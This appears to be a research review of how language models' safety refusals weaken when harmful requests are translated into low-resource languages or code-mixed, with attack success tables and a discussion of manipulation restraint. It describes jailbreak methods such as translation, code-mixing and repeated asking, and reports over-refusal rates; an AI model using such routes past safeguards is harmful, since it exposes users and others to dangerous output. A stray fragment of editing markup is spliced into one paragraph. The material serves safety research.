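# Safety refusals in low-resource languages, and what they predict about manipulation by language models

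## Refusal, manipulation restraint and language resources

A safety refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request as harmful. Developers train chatbots to refuse, and in English the training mostly works on plainly worded requests. It works less well in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Someone who translates a harmful request into one of these languages, often with a free tool, may get an answer that the same model would withhold in English. Researchers call this a translation attack and report its strength as an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe, compliant answer.

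Besides refusal, safety behaviours include manipulation restraint, a model's disposition not to influence people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Researchers have measured manipulation restraint far less than refusal, and mainly in English. If refusal weakens in Zulu or Bengali, manipulation restraint might weaken there too, depending on how a model acquires each behaviour and how much the two have in common.

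### How a model learns to refuse

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents in many languages, much of it web pages. The model gets most of its knowledge and its command of each language from pretraining, but not a settled habit of helping or declining. It may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, because both patterns occur on web pages.

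The second stage turns this model into an assistant. Developers first collect demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies, and train the model to produce similar replies. Then they collect preference data, which consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these pairs to train a reward model to score the better reply higher. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, describe the reward model as a proxy for human judgement. They add that companies follow this training with red-teaming, in which testers look for ways past the safeguards so that developers can block them.

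Refusal comes from the second stage. The training data includes harmful prompts, for which the better reply is a refusal, and harmless ones, for which the better reply is an answer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, which is the main check on over-refusal (declining a harmless request on safety grounds). So the model has to learn from examples how to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

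Safety training examples are written in particular languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to safety training that does not properly regulate the multilingual ability models gain in pretraining. If a language is missing from the safety data, good behaviour in that language has to come from cross-lingual transfer, where behaviour learned in one language carries over to languages not used in that training.

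Manipulation restraint must also come from the second stage, though probably less directly. A developer can list thousands of harmful requests and attach a refusal to each, but no comparable list exists for manipulation, because almost any request for advice could get a manipulative reply.

### What counts as a low-resource language

Studies draw the line around "low-resource" in different places, and two criteria account for much of the literature.

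The older one comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. It classed each language by its number of labelled datasets in two large research catalogues and its number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, which together have about a billion speakers and virtually no data. Class 5 holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 3 languages, such as Bengali, Indonesian and Hebrew, have a strong presence on the web but few labelled datasets. For their tests, Yong, Menghini and Bach treated classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as middle and classes 4 and 5 as high.

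Deng and colleagues used a simpler rule, based on data from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes large copies of the web. Common Crawl automatically detects each page's primary language and reports the percentage of pages in each language. Under the rule, a language is high-resource if its share exceeds 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%.

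The two rules disagree on two of the five non-English languages that appear in both Yong, Menghini and Bach's tests and Deng and colleagues' main tests. Bengali is medium-resource in the first study and low-resource in the second, while Arabic is high-resource in the first and medium-resource in the second. Chinese and Italian are high-resource in both, and Thai is medium-resource in both. A claim such as "the failure is confined to low-resource languages" can therefore be true under one rule and false under the other. A low-resource language can also have many speakers. Deng and colleagues put Bengali at 285 million native speakers.

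A language's tier can also change as its share of web data changes. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied the same cut-offs to the same languages using newer web shares, from November 2024. Deng and colleagues had picked ten languages for each tier, but the newer shares put eleven in the high tier, ten in the medium tier and nine in the low tier, with Bengali now counted as medium. Web share is also a limited measure, because Common Crawl's detector recognises only 160 languages and Common Crawl (2024) says that its data has always leaned towards English.

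The label "low-resource" can refer to a shortage of text or a shortage of annotated data. Researchers often apply it to Persian, yet in July 2026 Persian accounted for 0.70% of Common Crawl's pages, slightly more than Arabic at 0.65% (English had 40.58%), and Persian text collections run to tens of billions of words and word-pieces. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) argue in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that Persian lacks annotation in particular areas, including preference data.

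text's source title, if any, and none is added.
- All figures are unchanged.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Web share is a reasonable guide to what a model could have learned in pretraining, but it does not directly measure the second stage of training, where refusal comes from. Joshi and colleagues do count labelled data, but in 2020 that meant datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering, so their counts are little help in estimating preference data, which consists of pairs of chatbot replies. No criterion in common use measures the amount of safety training in a language, and outsiders mostly cannot measure it because developers do not publish the data. The limited public evidence suggests that prepared datasets lean towards English more than the web does. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) finds that English-only data makes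 up 57.4% of the dataset volume on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing such data, while English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers. The corresponding figures for Arabic are 0.2%, 0.7% and 4.1%. The Hugging Face figures cover datasets of every kind, so they are only weak evidence about preference data.

### Mismatched generalization

Most later work on language gaps starts from an explanation that Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. Developers pretrain a model on a larger and more varied body of text than they use for safety training, so the model acquires many abilities that safety training never covered. When pretraining covers a kind of input but safety training does not, the model understands the input and responds without applying the refusal behavior it learned.

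They distinguish this from another failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to be safe. Someone has to design a prompt to create that conflict, but an ordinary request can cause a mismatch if it is in a form that the safety data missed. The difference matters for translation because a Swahili speaker produces such a request by writing normally.

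Wei and colleagues tested the idea by looking for forms of input that large models very likely learn to read in pretraining but that safety data very likely omits. They tried these on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of early 2023. Refusal failed often enough that they warned against assuming that safety training extends far beyond its examples. They noted that developers had claimed it generalises across languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach later read GPT-4's failure on translated requests as an instance of the same gap between pretraining and safety training.

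This explanation is good but partly a guess. Wei and colleagues could not see either company's safety data, so they could only call it "likely". Yong, Menghini and Bach concede that they show how a translated request gets past GPT-4's safeguards, but not why. A behavioural test alone cannot show whether the refusal examples were missing or the model had them but failed to recognise the harm in a language it reads poorly.

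The explanation makes a testable prediction that harm should peak in languages where the model is moderately competent. A translation attack produces something dangerous only if the model can process the language well enough to interpret the request and write a usable answer, but has had too little safety training in that language to refuse. In a language the model can barely read, it may fail to refuse, but its answer will also fail. As pretraining improves, the peak should move towards smaller languages. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not close the gap, and may widen it, unless developers extend safety training to match.

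### How English-centred safety research is

Developers could extend it, and some do. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much attention researchers have given this. They gathered nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for language technology. They read each one, discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded which languages the rest studied.

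The survey found six English-only papers and one covering another language in 2020, compared with 118 and 35 in 2024. The five-year totals were 169 and 49. English appears almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. The imbalance is greatest in work on alignment and on attacks that get past refusal, the two topics most relevant here.

The field has grown enormously but stayed about as English-centred as it was. Yong, Ermis and colleagues say that the gap is widening, and in absolute numbers it is, from 5 papers to 83. The trend in proportions is much less clear. Papers covering languages other than English made up about 14% of the total in 2020, 27% in 2021, 15% in 2022 and 23% in 2024, and the early years contain so few papers that one more or less would shift the figure.

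Paper counts also overstate how much attention the smaller languages get. Swahili and Telugu appear almost only in large multilingual comparisons, and Afrikaans appears in one paper, alongside about thirty other languages. Such comparisons give each language little of the close study that would reveal problems particular to it. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention that they studied English, while all the papers that cover other languages name the languages they studied. Readers of those English-only papers could easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

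The developers' own reports show a similar pattern. Yong, Ermis and colleagues looked at 24 models that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and had a published technical report from their developer. Twenty of the models support many languages, but only five of the reports describe safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Some developers may do such work without reporting it, so the actual number could be higher.

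The review covers only ACL venues, a limitation that Yong, Ermis and colleagues acknowledge, and a good deal of safety work appears at machine-learning conferences or as preprints. They chose ACL because they think it is the most linguistically diverse part of the field. If they are right, a wider count would show less linguistic diversity. The review also stops at 2024, and the field moves quickly. The researchers write that training a model to be less toxic or biased seems to transfer fairly well from one language to others, while training it to refuse does not. If two safety behaviours can differ that much, we can't assume that a third, such as manipulation restraint, will transfer in the same way as refusal.

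### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

A definition of manipulation should exclude ordinary advice. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) start from persuasion, which they define as any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about the persuader's goal, and succeeds only if the reasons withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts.

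Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to renew a photo-storage subscription. The chatbot might point out that the user's pictures fill a tenth of the space and would fit in the free plan, or that the paid plan keeps backups the free one lacks. Either reply is rational persuasion. If the chatbot falsely says that the price doubles at midnight, it deceives the user by deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. If the chatbot writes that people who care about their families do not gamble with their memories, it may have stated nothing false, but it appeals to guilt when the user wanted reasons. Identifiable moves like the invented deadline and the appeal to guilt are manipulative cues.

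Coercion, unlike manipulation, removes options by force, as the storage company would if it locked the user's pictures away until the user paid. Nudging changes how the options are laid out, for example by ticking the renewal box in advance. A chatbot that only writes text has limited means to coerce or nudge users, but it can still manipulate them.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whether or not the attempt to manipulate them works. Outcome harm occurs when the person changes their mind or acts, and is worse off for it. Process harm leads to a measure of propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and outcome harm leads to a measure of efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result.

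### Refusal and manipulation restraint side by side

Refusal depends on the model recognizing something harmful in the request. The question about photo storage is harmless in every language, so even a perfect detector of harmful requests would not flag it. Manipulation restraint has to operate while the model writes its answer, in any conversation where a reply could sway somebody. The two behaviours overlap when a person asks the model to write manipulative text, or when a company instructs its chatbot to push renewals, since the model could refuse those instructions. Outside that overlap, mismatched generalization has to take a different form, because the model must carry over to Bengali a standard for what a decent reply looks like, and recognizing harmful requests is of little help.

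Refusal is also close to a yes-or-no matter. Wei and colleagues classified each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and Yong, Menghini and Bach used the same scheme. It is crude, because a model can half-comply or give useless advice, but it yields a rate that researchers can compare across languages. A reply about the subscription, by contrast, might contain four good reasons and one sentence that appeals to guilt. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on where a researcher sets the threshold, and a model could become somewhat more manipulative in a language without any single reply crossing it.

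Deng and colleagues distinguish malicious users, who choose a language to defeat the safeguards, from ordinary speakers who get unsafe answers by accident. A malicious user wants the answer, and the harm mostly falls on others. Because such a user can try one language after another, the weakest language sets the level of protection for everyone, including English speakers. An ordinary speaker's risk depends on the failure rate in their own language. Manipulation nearly always resembles this second case. The user who asked about photo storage wanted advice, was the one harmed, and may never find out. A lapse in Zulu harms people who use the model in Zulu, even if no one is trying to exploit it.

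The last difference is that manipulation is harder to grade than refusal. A grader can recognise a failed refusal from the request and the reply, and a rough translation is often enough. Deng and colleagues translated replies into English before grading them and judged that the task did not demand high-quality translation. With manipulation, whether the midnight deadline is a cue depends on a fact outside the conversation. A sentence may read as warmth or as pressure depending on a form of address that is lost in English translation. Counting cues also does not measure efficacy, and in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how far people were swayed. Many studies now rely on an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. If such a judge finds few manipulative cues in Swahili replies, the model may have shown restraint,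 or the judge may have missed cues that a Swahili speaker would have caught.

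## Refusal rates when harmful requests are translated

Refusals are easier to count than manipulation, and researchers have counted them across languages since 2023. In the early results, models refused harmful requests in English but failed to refuse them in low-resource languages. Results from 2026 are mixed. Some models follow that pattern, some rarely fail to refuse in any language, and some fail most often in English.

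### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests, on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, into twelve languages and labelled GPT-4's replies by hand. The model engaged with five of the instructions (0.96%) in English, and with a far larger share in the four languages that the researchers classed as low-resource.

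| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

Rates in the other eight languages ranged from 0.58% in Italian to 13.27% in Bengali. They only roughly followed the data tiers, since Hindi, a high-resource language in this study, had a higher rate (6.54%) than mid-resource Ukrainian (2.31%).

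People usually quote a different number from this study, 79%. This is a combined score, which counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The average for a single one of those languages is about 35%. The 79% is therefore the success rate for an attacker who tries all four and keeps whichever answer works, and it overstates the risk for someone who just uses GPT-4 in Guarani. The gap between tiers is real, because Yong and colleagues also gave the other two tiers four tries, and their combined scores were only 22% and 11%. But the 0.96% for English comes from one attempt per instruction, so it isn't directly comparable to the 79%.

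If GPT-4's failures in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 84%, not far above the actual figure. An instruction's success in Zulu therefore only weakly predicted its success in Hmong.

GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the instructions in Hmong, a lower rate than in Zulu, yet attacks in Hmong succeeded only about half as often. Two thirds of the Hmong replies fall in the "unclear" column because they were neither refusals nor usable answers. GPT-4 might name the language and translate the request into English, repeat phrases, or misread the request, for instance by taking "script" to mean a theatre script instead of computer code. A low attack success rate can therefore come from either refusal or confusion. The pattern fits the prediction that harm peaks in languages where a model is moderately competent, but Yong and colleagues did not investigate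 whether the unclear replies came from bad machine translation or from GPT-4's own weakness in the language.

Even when translated requests succeeded, GPT-4's answers were often less detailed than its answers to a well-known English jailbreak prompt, which worked 56% of the time. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 wrote better in English.

### Eight open models in 60 languages

The 2023 figures cover only one old model. In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag published a much larger study, *How I Aligned Your Model*. They tested eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, on MSafeTemp, a new collection of harmful and harmless prompts built at ETH Zurich. The eight include models from OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, and three versions of Apertus, a Swiss model that ETH Zurich helped to build.

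The main test starts from 200 plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench, another public English set. The researchers split each request into a sentence frame and the few words that make it harmful, then produced up to fifteen variants per language by changing the wording and the specifics. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, graded the replies. An attack counts as successful only if the model complies unsafely, so a garbled answer counts as safe. To measure over-refusal, the researchers filled the same frames with harmless words and counted how often each model refused.

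The table gives average rates from Neuwinger and colleagues. "Original English" is the unchanged request, and "rewritten English" is the English version varied by the same process as the translations.

| Model | Original English (%) | Rewritten English (%) | Translated (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
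| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 |

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, refused all 200 original requests in English but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated ones. Someone who tested it only in English would have called it one of the safest models in the group. Meta's Llama gave fewer unsafe answers after translation, dropping from 13.0% on the original English requests to 5.3%, although part of that drop comes from the rewriting. The rewritten English prompts are the fairer comparison, and Llama gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of those.

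Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an average attack success rate under 1% in translation and refuses only 3.5% of harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has an equally low attack success rate but refuses 31.8% of harmless requests. That second figure is probably too high, because some of the requests labeled harmless may have been reasonable to refuse. When fluent speakers checked a sample of the prompts in eleven languages, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. But all eight models were tested with the same labels, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B also belongs to the same model family as the judge, which could make its attack success rate look lower than it is.

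Whether translation makes a model more or less safe also depends on the prompts. In a second test, Neuwinger and colleagues used 500 requests from WildGuardMix in 44 languages. Nearly all of these requests already contain some adversarial framing. Google's Gemma had become slightly safer in translation on HarmBench, but on these prompts its rate rose from 0.8% to 3.2%. Qwen's over-refusal rose to 17.0%.

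These averages all count one attempt per variant. The results are much worse if a model fails on a request whenever any variant gets an unsafe answer. Each HarmBench request had roughly 870 translated variants. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, every request that the model had refused in its original form got an unsafe answer in at least one variant. Even for Qwen, the share was 42%. Like the 79% figure, but on a larger scale, these cumulative figures show how hard it is to make a model refuse every variant, and they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe answer.

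Small changes in wording also determine many outcomes. With one set of specifics per template, 12.3% of the Apertus-70B templates produced an unsafe answer, compared with 29.9% with all the sets. A study that translates each request once, as Yong and colleagues did, is sampling from quite a noisy process.

### What the averages hide

Apertus-v1.5 looks safe on average, at 1.9% across sixty languages, but Neuwinger and colleagues report rates of 15.5% in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa, 9.0% in Zulu and 8.4% in Swahili, compared with 0.1% in Chinese and German. For this model, the familiar claim that safety is weaker in low-resource languages holds up well, and the average hides this because better-served languages dominate it.

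Llama's average is misleading in a different way. Its attack success rate is below 1% in Dutch, Spanish and Swedish but 14.5% in Japanese, 15.7% in Nepali and 16.0% in Yoruba. Llama fails more often in fifteen of the 59 languages other than English than it does on the rewritten English prompts. Japanese is a high-resource language, so scarcity of text can't be the whole explanation. Olmo's attack success rate is highest in Albanian (25.8%), Bengali (25.1%) and Greek (24.4%). It is only 7.8% in Amharic, where one might expect the worst result. Perhaps Olmo writes Amharic too badly to give usable answers, as seems to have happened with GPT-4 in Hmong, but the attack success rate alone isn't enough to confirm that.

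Over-refusal rates by language help to interpret these numbers. Llama declines 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch, where it almost never gives an unsafe answer, and 0.3% in Yoruba, where it often does. It declines 0.7% in both English and Japanese. Apertus-v1.5 declines 33.0% of harmless requests in English, 3.1% in Yoruba and none in Hausa. Olmo declines 11.7% in English and 1.4% in Albanian.

In the languages where these models answer more harmful requests, they also tend to decline fewer harmless ones. Part of what looks like a loss of judgement may be that the model declines requests of any kind less readily, even if it can still tell harmful from harmless as well as before. It could also lose some of that ability at the same time. These figures do not separate the two effects cleanly, because replies that count as "not unsafe" include useless ones as well as refusals.

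This distinction affects what a refusal gap could predict about whether a model will avoid manipulation. If Llama answers harmful requests more often in Yoruba mainly because it declines fewer requests of every kind, its Yoruba advice need not be more manipulative, since a general readiness to decline has no obvious counterpart when a model gives advice. It would be more worrying if Llama were worse at recognizing harm in Yoruba.

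### Translated and localized requests

A request translated into Thai or Polish usually still refers to groups, institutions and events that are generic or come from the English-speaking world. A localized request replaces them with ones from the place where people speak the language. In one Swiss German example, the translated request is for excuses not to hire older people, and the localized version replaces older people with asylum seekers.

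Neuwinger and colleagues expected localization to widen the range of harms they could test. They used a language model to compile a profile of local groups, organisations and sensitive events for nearly every language, then substituted these into a request only where an automated judge found that they fitted. About 27% of the HarmBench templates had a suitable substitute. The method favours requests about people and institutions, so the localized set is not representative of the full one.

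On HarmBench, localized versions of harmful requests, which use local content, had lower attack success than translated versions of the same templates for five of seven leading models, but higher attack success for Apertus-8B. The decrease may be because a reference to a real extremist group or a well-known atrocity is easier to recognise as dangerous than a generic phrase, although the researchers did not test this.

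Localization did turn up different failures. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the specifics, generic and local versions got through about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got through in either form got through in both. Of those that got through in only one form, roughly 45% did so in the local form. A developer who tested only translations would therefore miss many requests that matter to local speakers, even if the overall rate was accurate.

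The dataset is large, but the evidence for its cultural quality is limited. The fluent speakers rated cultural fit at 4.46 out of 5, but each of the eleven languages had only one or two submissions, and the eleven did not include Yoruba, Zulu, Swahili or Bengali. The reviewed languages were mostly European, while several of the worst safety results are in African languages.

### Closed models that fail more often in English

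The ETH Zurich test covers only open models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, looked at closed ones. They tested sixteen models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four settings of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. The prompts came from MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 requests in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, giving 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 graded.

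English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, but the configurations aren't independent. Counted by model, English was the least safe for six of sixteen, and four of those six are versions of xAI's Grok. The other two are DeepSeek's chat model and one of the two Claude models. As the earlier research would predict, the GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

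Grok shows a large reversal, with unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali across its configurations. In the versions that answer without an extended reasoning step, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Compared with the other models in the group, Grok gave unsafe answers often in every language, and it did so most often in English.

Grok's apparent safety in the other languages is probably not due to misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues ran an automated check of its English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese replies for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or an off-topic answer. About 2% of replies showed such signs, and removing them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed compliance in English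 but short refusals in the low-resource languages. However, the automated check counted every refusal as genuine, so it would miss cases where Grok understood just enough of a prompt to become cautious.

The reversal could also come from the test set. MultiJail consists of English prompts and their translations, and some prompts may work best in the original. The Stanford group repeated the analysis on XSafety, a separate collection, and English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal therefore appears with both sets of prompts, but which models show it depends on the set. That weakens any explanation based purely on how one company trains its models.

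Both 2026 studies leave out many of the most capable systems. The open models they test are moderate in size, and most of the closed ones are their developers' smaller, cheaper products, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Developers could fill this gap by publishing refusal rates for each language, but the survey of technical reports described earlier found few that covered multilingual safety work.

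### Separating the possible causes

An unsafe reply in Javanese could mean that the model is generally unsafe, that the request is a hard one in any language, that the model handles Javanese badly, or that this request causes particular trouble in Javanese. An attack success rate lumps these together. Zhang and colleagues tried to pull them apart with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Here the students are models, and a safe reply is a correct answer. They estimated the chance of one as:

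P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. In the second, β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds across all requests, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this request in this language. If the two brackets are equal, the model gives a safe reply half the time. The remaining term, α, sets how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

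In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so each measures a departure from English. One can't tell from the data alone whether a language is harder overall or whether many of its requests happen to be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that most values of τ are small, and they used 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages as fixed points. They treat the choice of these points as imperfect. The English reversal appeared in 19 to 22 configurations whichever of the ten languages they used as the baseline, so it does not depend on that choice.

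The approach can predict replies it has not seen, which is some reason to trust it. When the researchers withheld all data from one language, the fitted model still scored safe replies above unsafe ones in 87.5% of comparisons, while predictions based on each language's average rates did no better than chance. Much of a language model's behavior in a new language therefore depends on how safe it is in general and how hard the request is. The fitted model did less well on an unfamiliar family of language models, where looking up how other models had handled the same request in the same language worked slightly better.

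Zhang and colleagues found that Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%) had the largest shares of requests with extra difficulty, measured by τ, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. The extreme cases were mostly about physical matters such as theft and weapons, and less often about discrimination. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Most of the variation was specific to particular requests in particular languages, so broad statements such as "models are weak in Swahili" predict individual failures poorly.

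Bad translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming up a car, and another turned illegal drugs into medicine. Models often answered these altered questions, and the judge marked many of the answers as unsafe. Such errors inflate the apparent gap, because the model may have responded sensibly to the question it received. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked, even though the dataset's creators had used native translators. The check covered Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but not the two languages with the largest gaps.

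Cultural mismatch is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weak. Native speakers reviewed 30 extreme cases in which the translation was perfect, and in 12 they saw a concept foreign to the culture or a change in how threatening the request sounded. Nobody reviewed ordinary cases this way, so 12 out of 30 could be typical of any American-written test set translated into Bengali or Chinese. Zhang and colleagues rightly call this explanation tentative.

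They also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. Given the same request ten times, a model was more likely to refuse on some attempts and answer on others, so a user who gets a refusal in Javanese may get an answer by asking again. The other two studies could not detect this because they recorded only a model's single most likely reply.

These results don't explain why a model fails. "Extra difficulty in Swahili" describes a pattern in the replies, and the replies don't show whether the model missed the harm or had seen too few refusals in Swahili. Better Swahili comprehension would help a model that misses the harm, but it might make a model that lacks refusal training more dangerous by improving its answers. For the English reversal, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have set different balances between helpfulness and caution, but they say they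 can't explain the mechanism.

All three studies also start from requests written in English. Speakers of Swahili or Bengali may ask for different things, in less formal language, and they often mix in English words or type in the Latin alphabet. Zhang and colleagues know of no safety benchmark that native speakers wrote from scratch and that still allows a fair comparison between languages. The published rates therefore describe how models respond to translated English requests, which is close to a translation attack but less like everyday use.

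## Prompts that mix languages or scripts

The studies of translated requests put each request into a single language, in its usual script, but many bilingual people don't write that way. In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a review of research on mixed-language text, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) call mixing the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging apps.

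### Switching, mixing and romanizing

A Hindi speaker might write one sentence in Hindi and the next in English, which is code-switching between sentences. The same speaker might put English nouns into a Hindi sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. Hindi is then the matrix language, supplying the grammar and word order, and English is the embedded language, supplying some of the words. The speaker might also use romanization, writing only in Hindi but with Latin letters.

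People often mix languages and change scripts in the same message. One of the combinations researchers study most is Hindi mixed with English and typed in Latin letters. When a model fails on such a message, the cause could be the mixing, the script, or the Hindi itself.

Safety training probably contains few examples of any of these forms, so the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described could affect all of them. Switching between sentences looks the least risky, since a model that refuses a harmful English sentence should still recognise it after a Hindi greeting, though none of the studies below tests this case separately. Mixing within a sentence puts familiar words into unfamiliar sequences. A model may have learned both the Hindi and the English word for "poison" without training on either in a mixed sentence.

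A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Romanization changes how words are spelled, and people often romanize the same word in several ways. A word that signals danger in its usual spelling may then reach the model as a string of uninformative fragments.

But Latin letters could also help a model understand a prompt. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports that models converting text between scripts pass through a romanized form internally, and that Latin script seems to be their default for output. Gupta and colleagues describe work in which romanized examples improved performance in languages that models otherwise split badly into tokens. Like better comprehension of Swahili, this could make a model either safer or more dangerous.

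### Code-mixed questions compared with English ones

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compared English questions with code-mixed versions in ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali, German and Japanese. Each code-mixed question used the other language's grammar, with about 60% of the content in that language and the rest in English. The 814 generic questions covered harms that most cultures recognise, such as extremism and corruption, while about 300 local questions covered sensitivities particular to one culture, such as caste discrimination. Three fairly small open models answered the questions, and GPT-4o judged their replies.

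| Model | Generic, English (%) | Generic, mixed (%) | Local, English (%) | Local, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 9.19 | 67.58 | 36.63 | 68.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.84 | 49.08 | 74.79 | 84.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.24 | 72.07 | 74.16 | 84.66 |

These attack success rates come from the paper's table and match the averages of its ten language rows. The paper's text gives slightly different generic figures for phi-4, 9.46% and 69.08%. The rates for Llama and Mistral rose less on the local set, but both models already gave harmful answers to about three quarters of those questions in English, so their rates had little room to rise. Many of the published examples are loaded questions that assume something degrading about a group, and a reply counts as "harmful" if it accepts the assumption, which is quite different from giving dangerous instructions.

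The rises are large, but Banerjee and colleagues can't show that mixing caused them, because they did not test the same questions written entirely in Hindi or German. The increase may come from using another language at all. Scarcity of text doesn't explain the rises well, since phi-4's biggest jump on the generic set, from 8.11% to 84.32%, was in German, which has plenty of text.

The researchers used attribution analysis, which estimates how much each word of a prompt contributed to the model's reply, to look for a cause. In one Hindi example, the word meaning "damage" scored 0.33, compared with 0.92 for its English counterpart, while the score for the neutral word "sites" barely changed. To compare many prompts, they ranked the words by score and gave each word the value 1/rank. A word's drift is its value in the English prompt minus its value in the mixed one. A word that falls from first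 place to fourth has a drift of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, while a word that falls from tenth to twentieth has a drift of 0.05, so drift mainly reflects changes among the top few words.

Hostile words fell furthest in rank when the English question got a safe reply and the mixed one got a harmful reply. The ranks stayed fairly stable when both replies were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model stops detecting the harmful cues. That may be right, but the scores depend on the reply the model gave. A refusal naturally depends on the offensive words, while a compliant answer depends more on the rest of the question. The drop in rank could therefore be a result of complying rather than its cause. The stable cases don't settle this because the type of reply did not change in them.

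In a further experiment, the researchers translated only the most toxic word of an English question into Bengali and asked Mistral for a code-mixed answer. The attack success rate was 28%, compared with 64% for fully mixed questions. When they translated more neutral words instead, the rates were much closer to those for full mixing. Disguising the toxic word therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, and the rest of the sentence seems to matter more. These results fit better with the idea that unusual sequences weaken refusal than with the idea that rare word pieces do.

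### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

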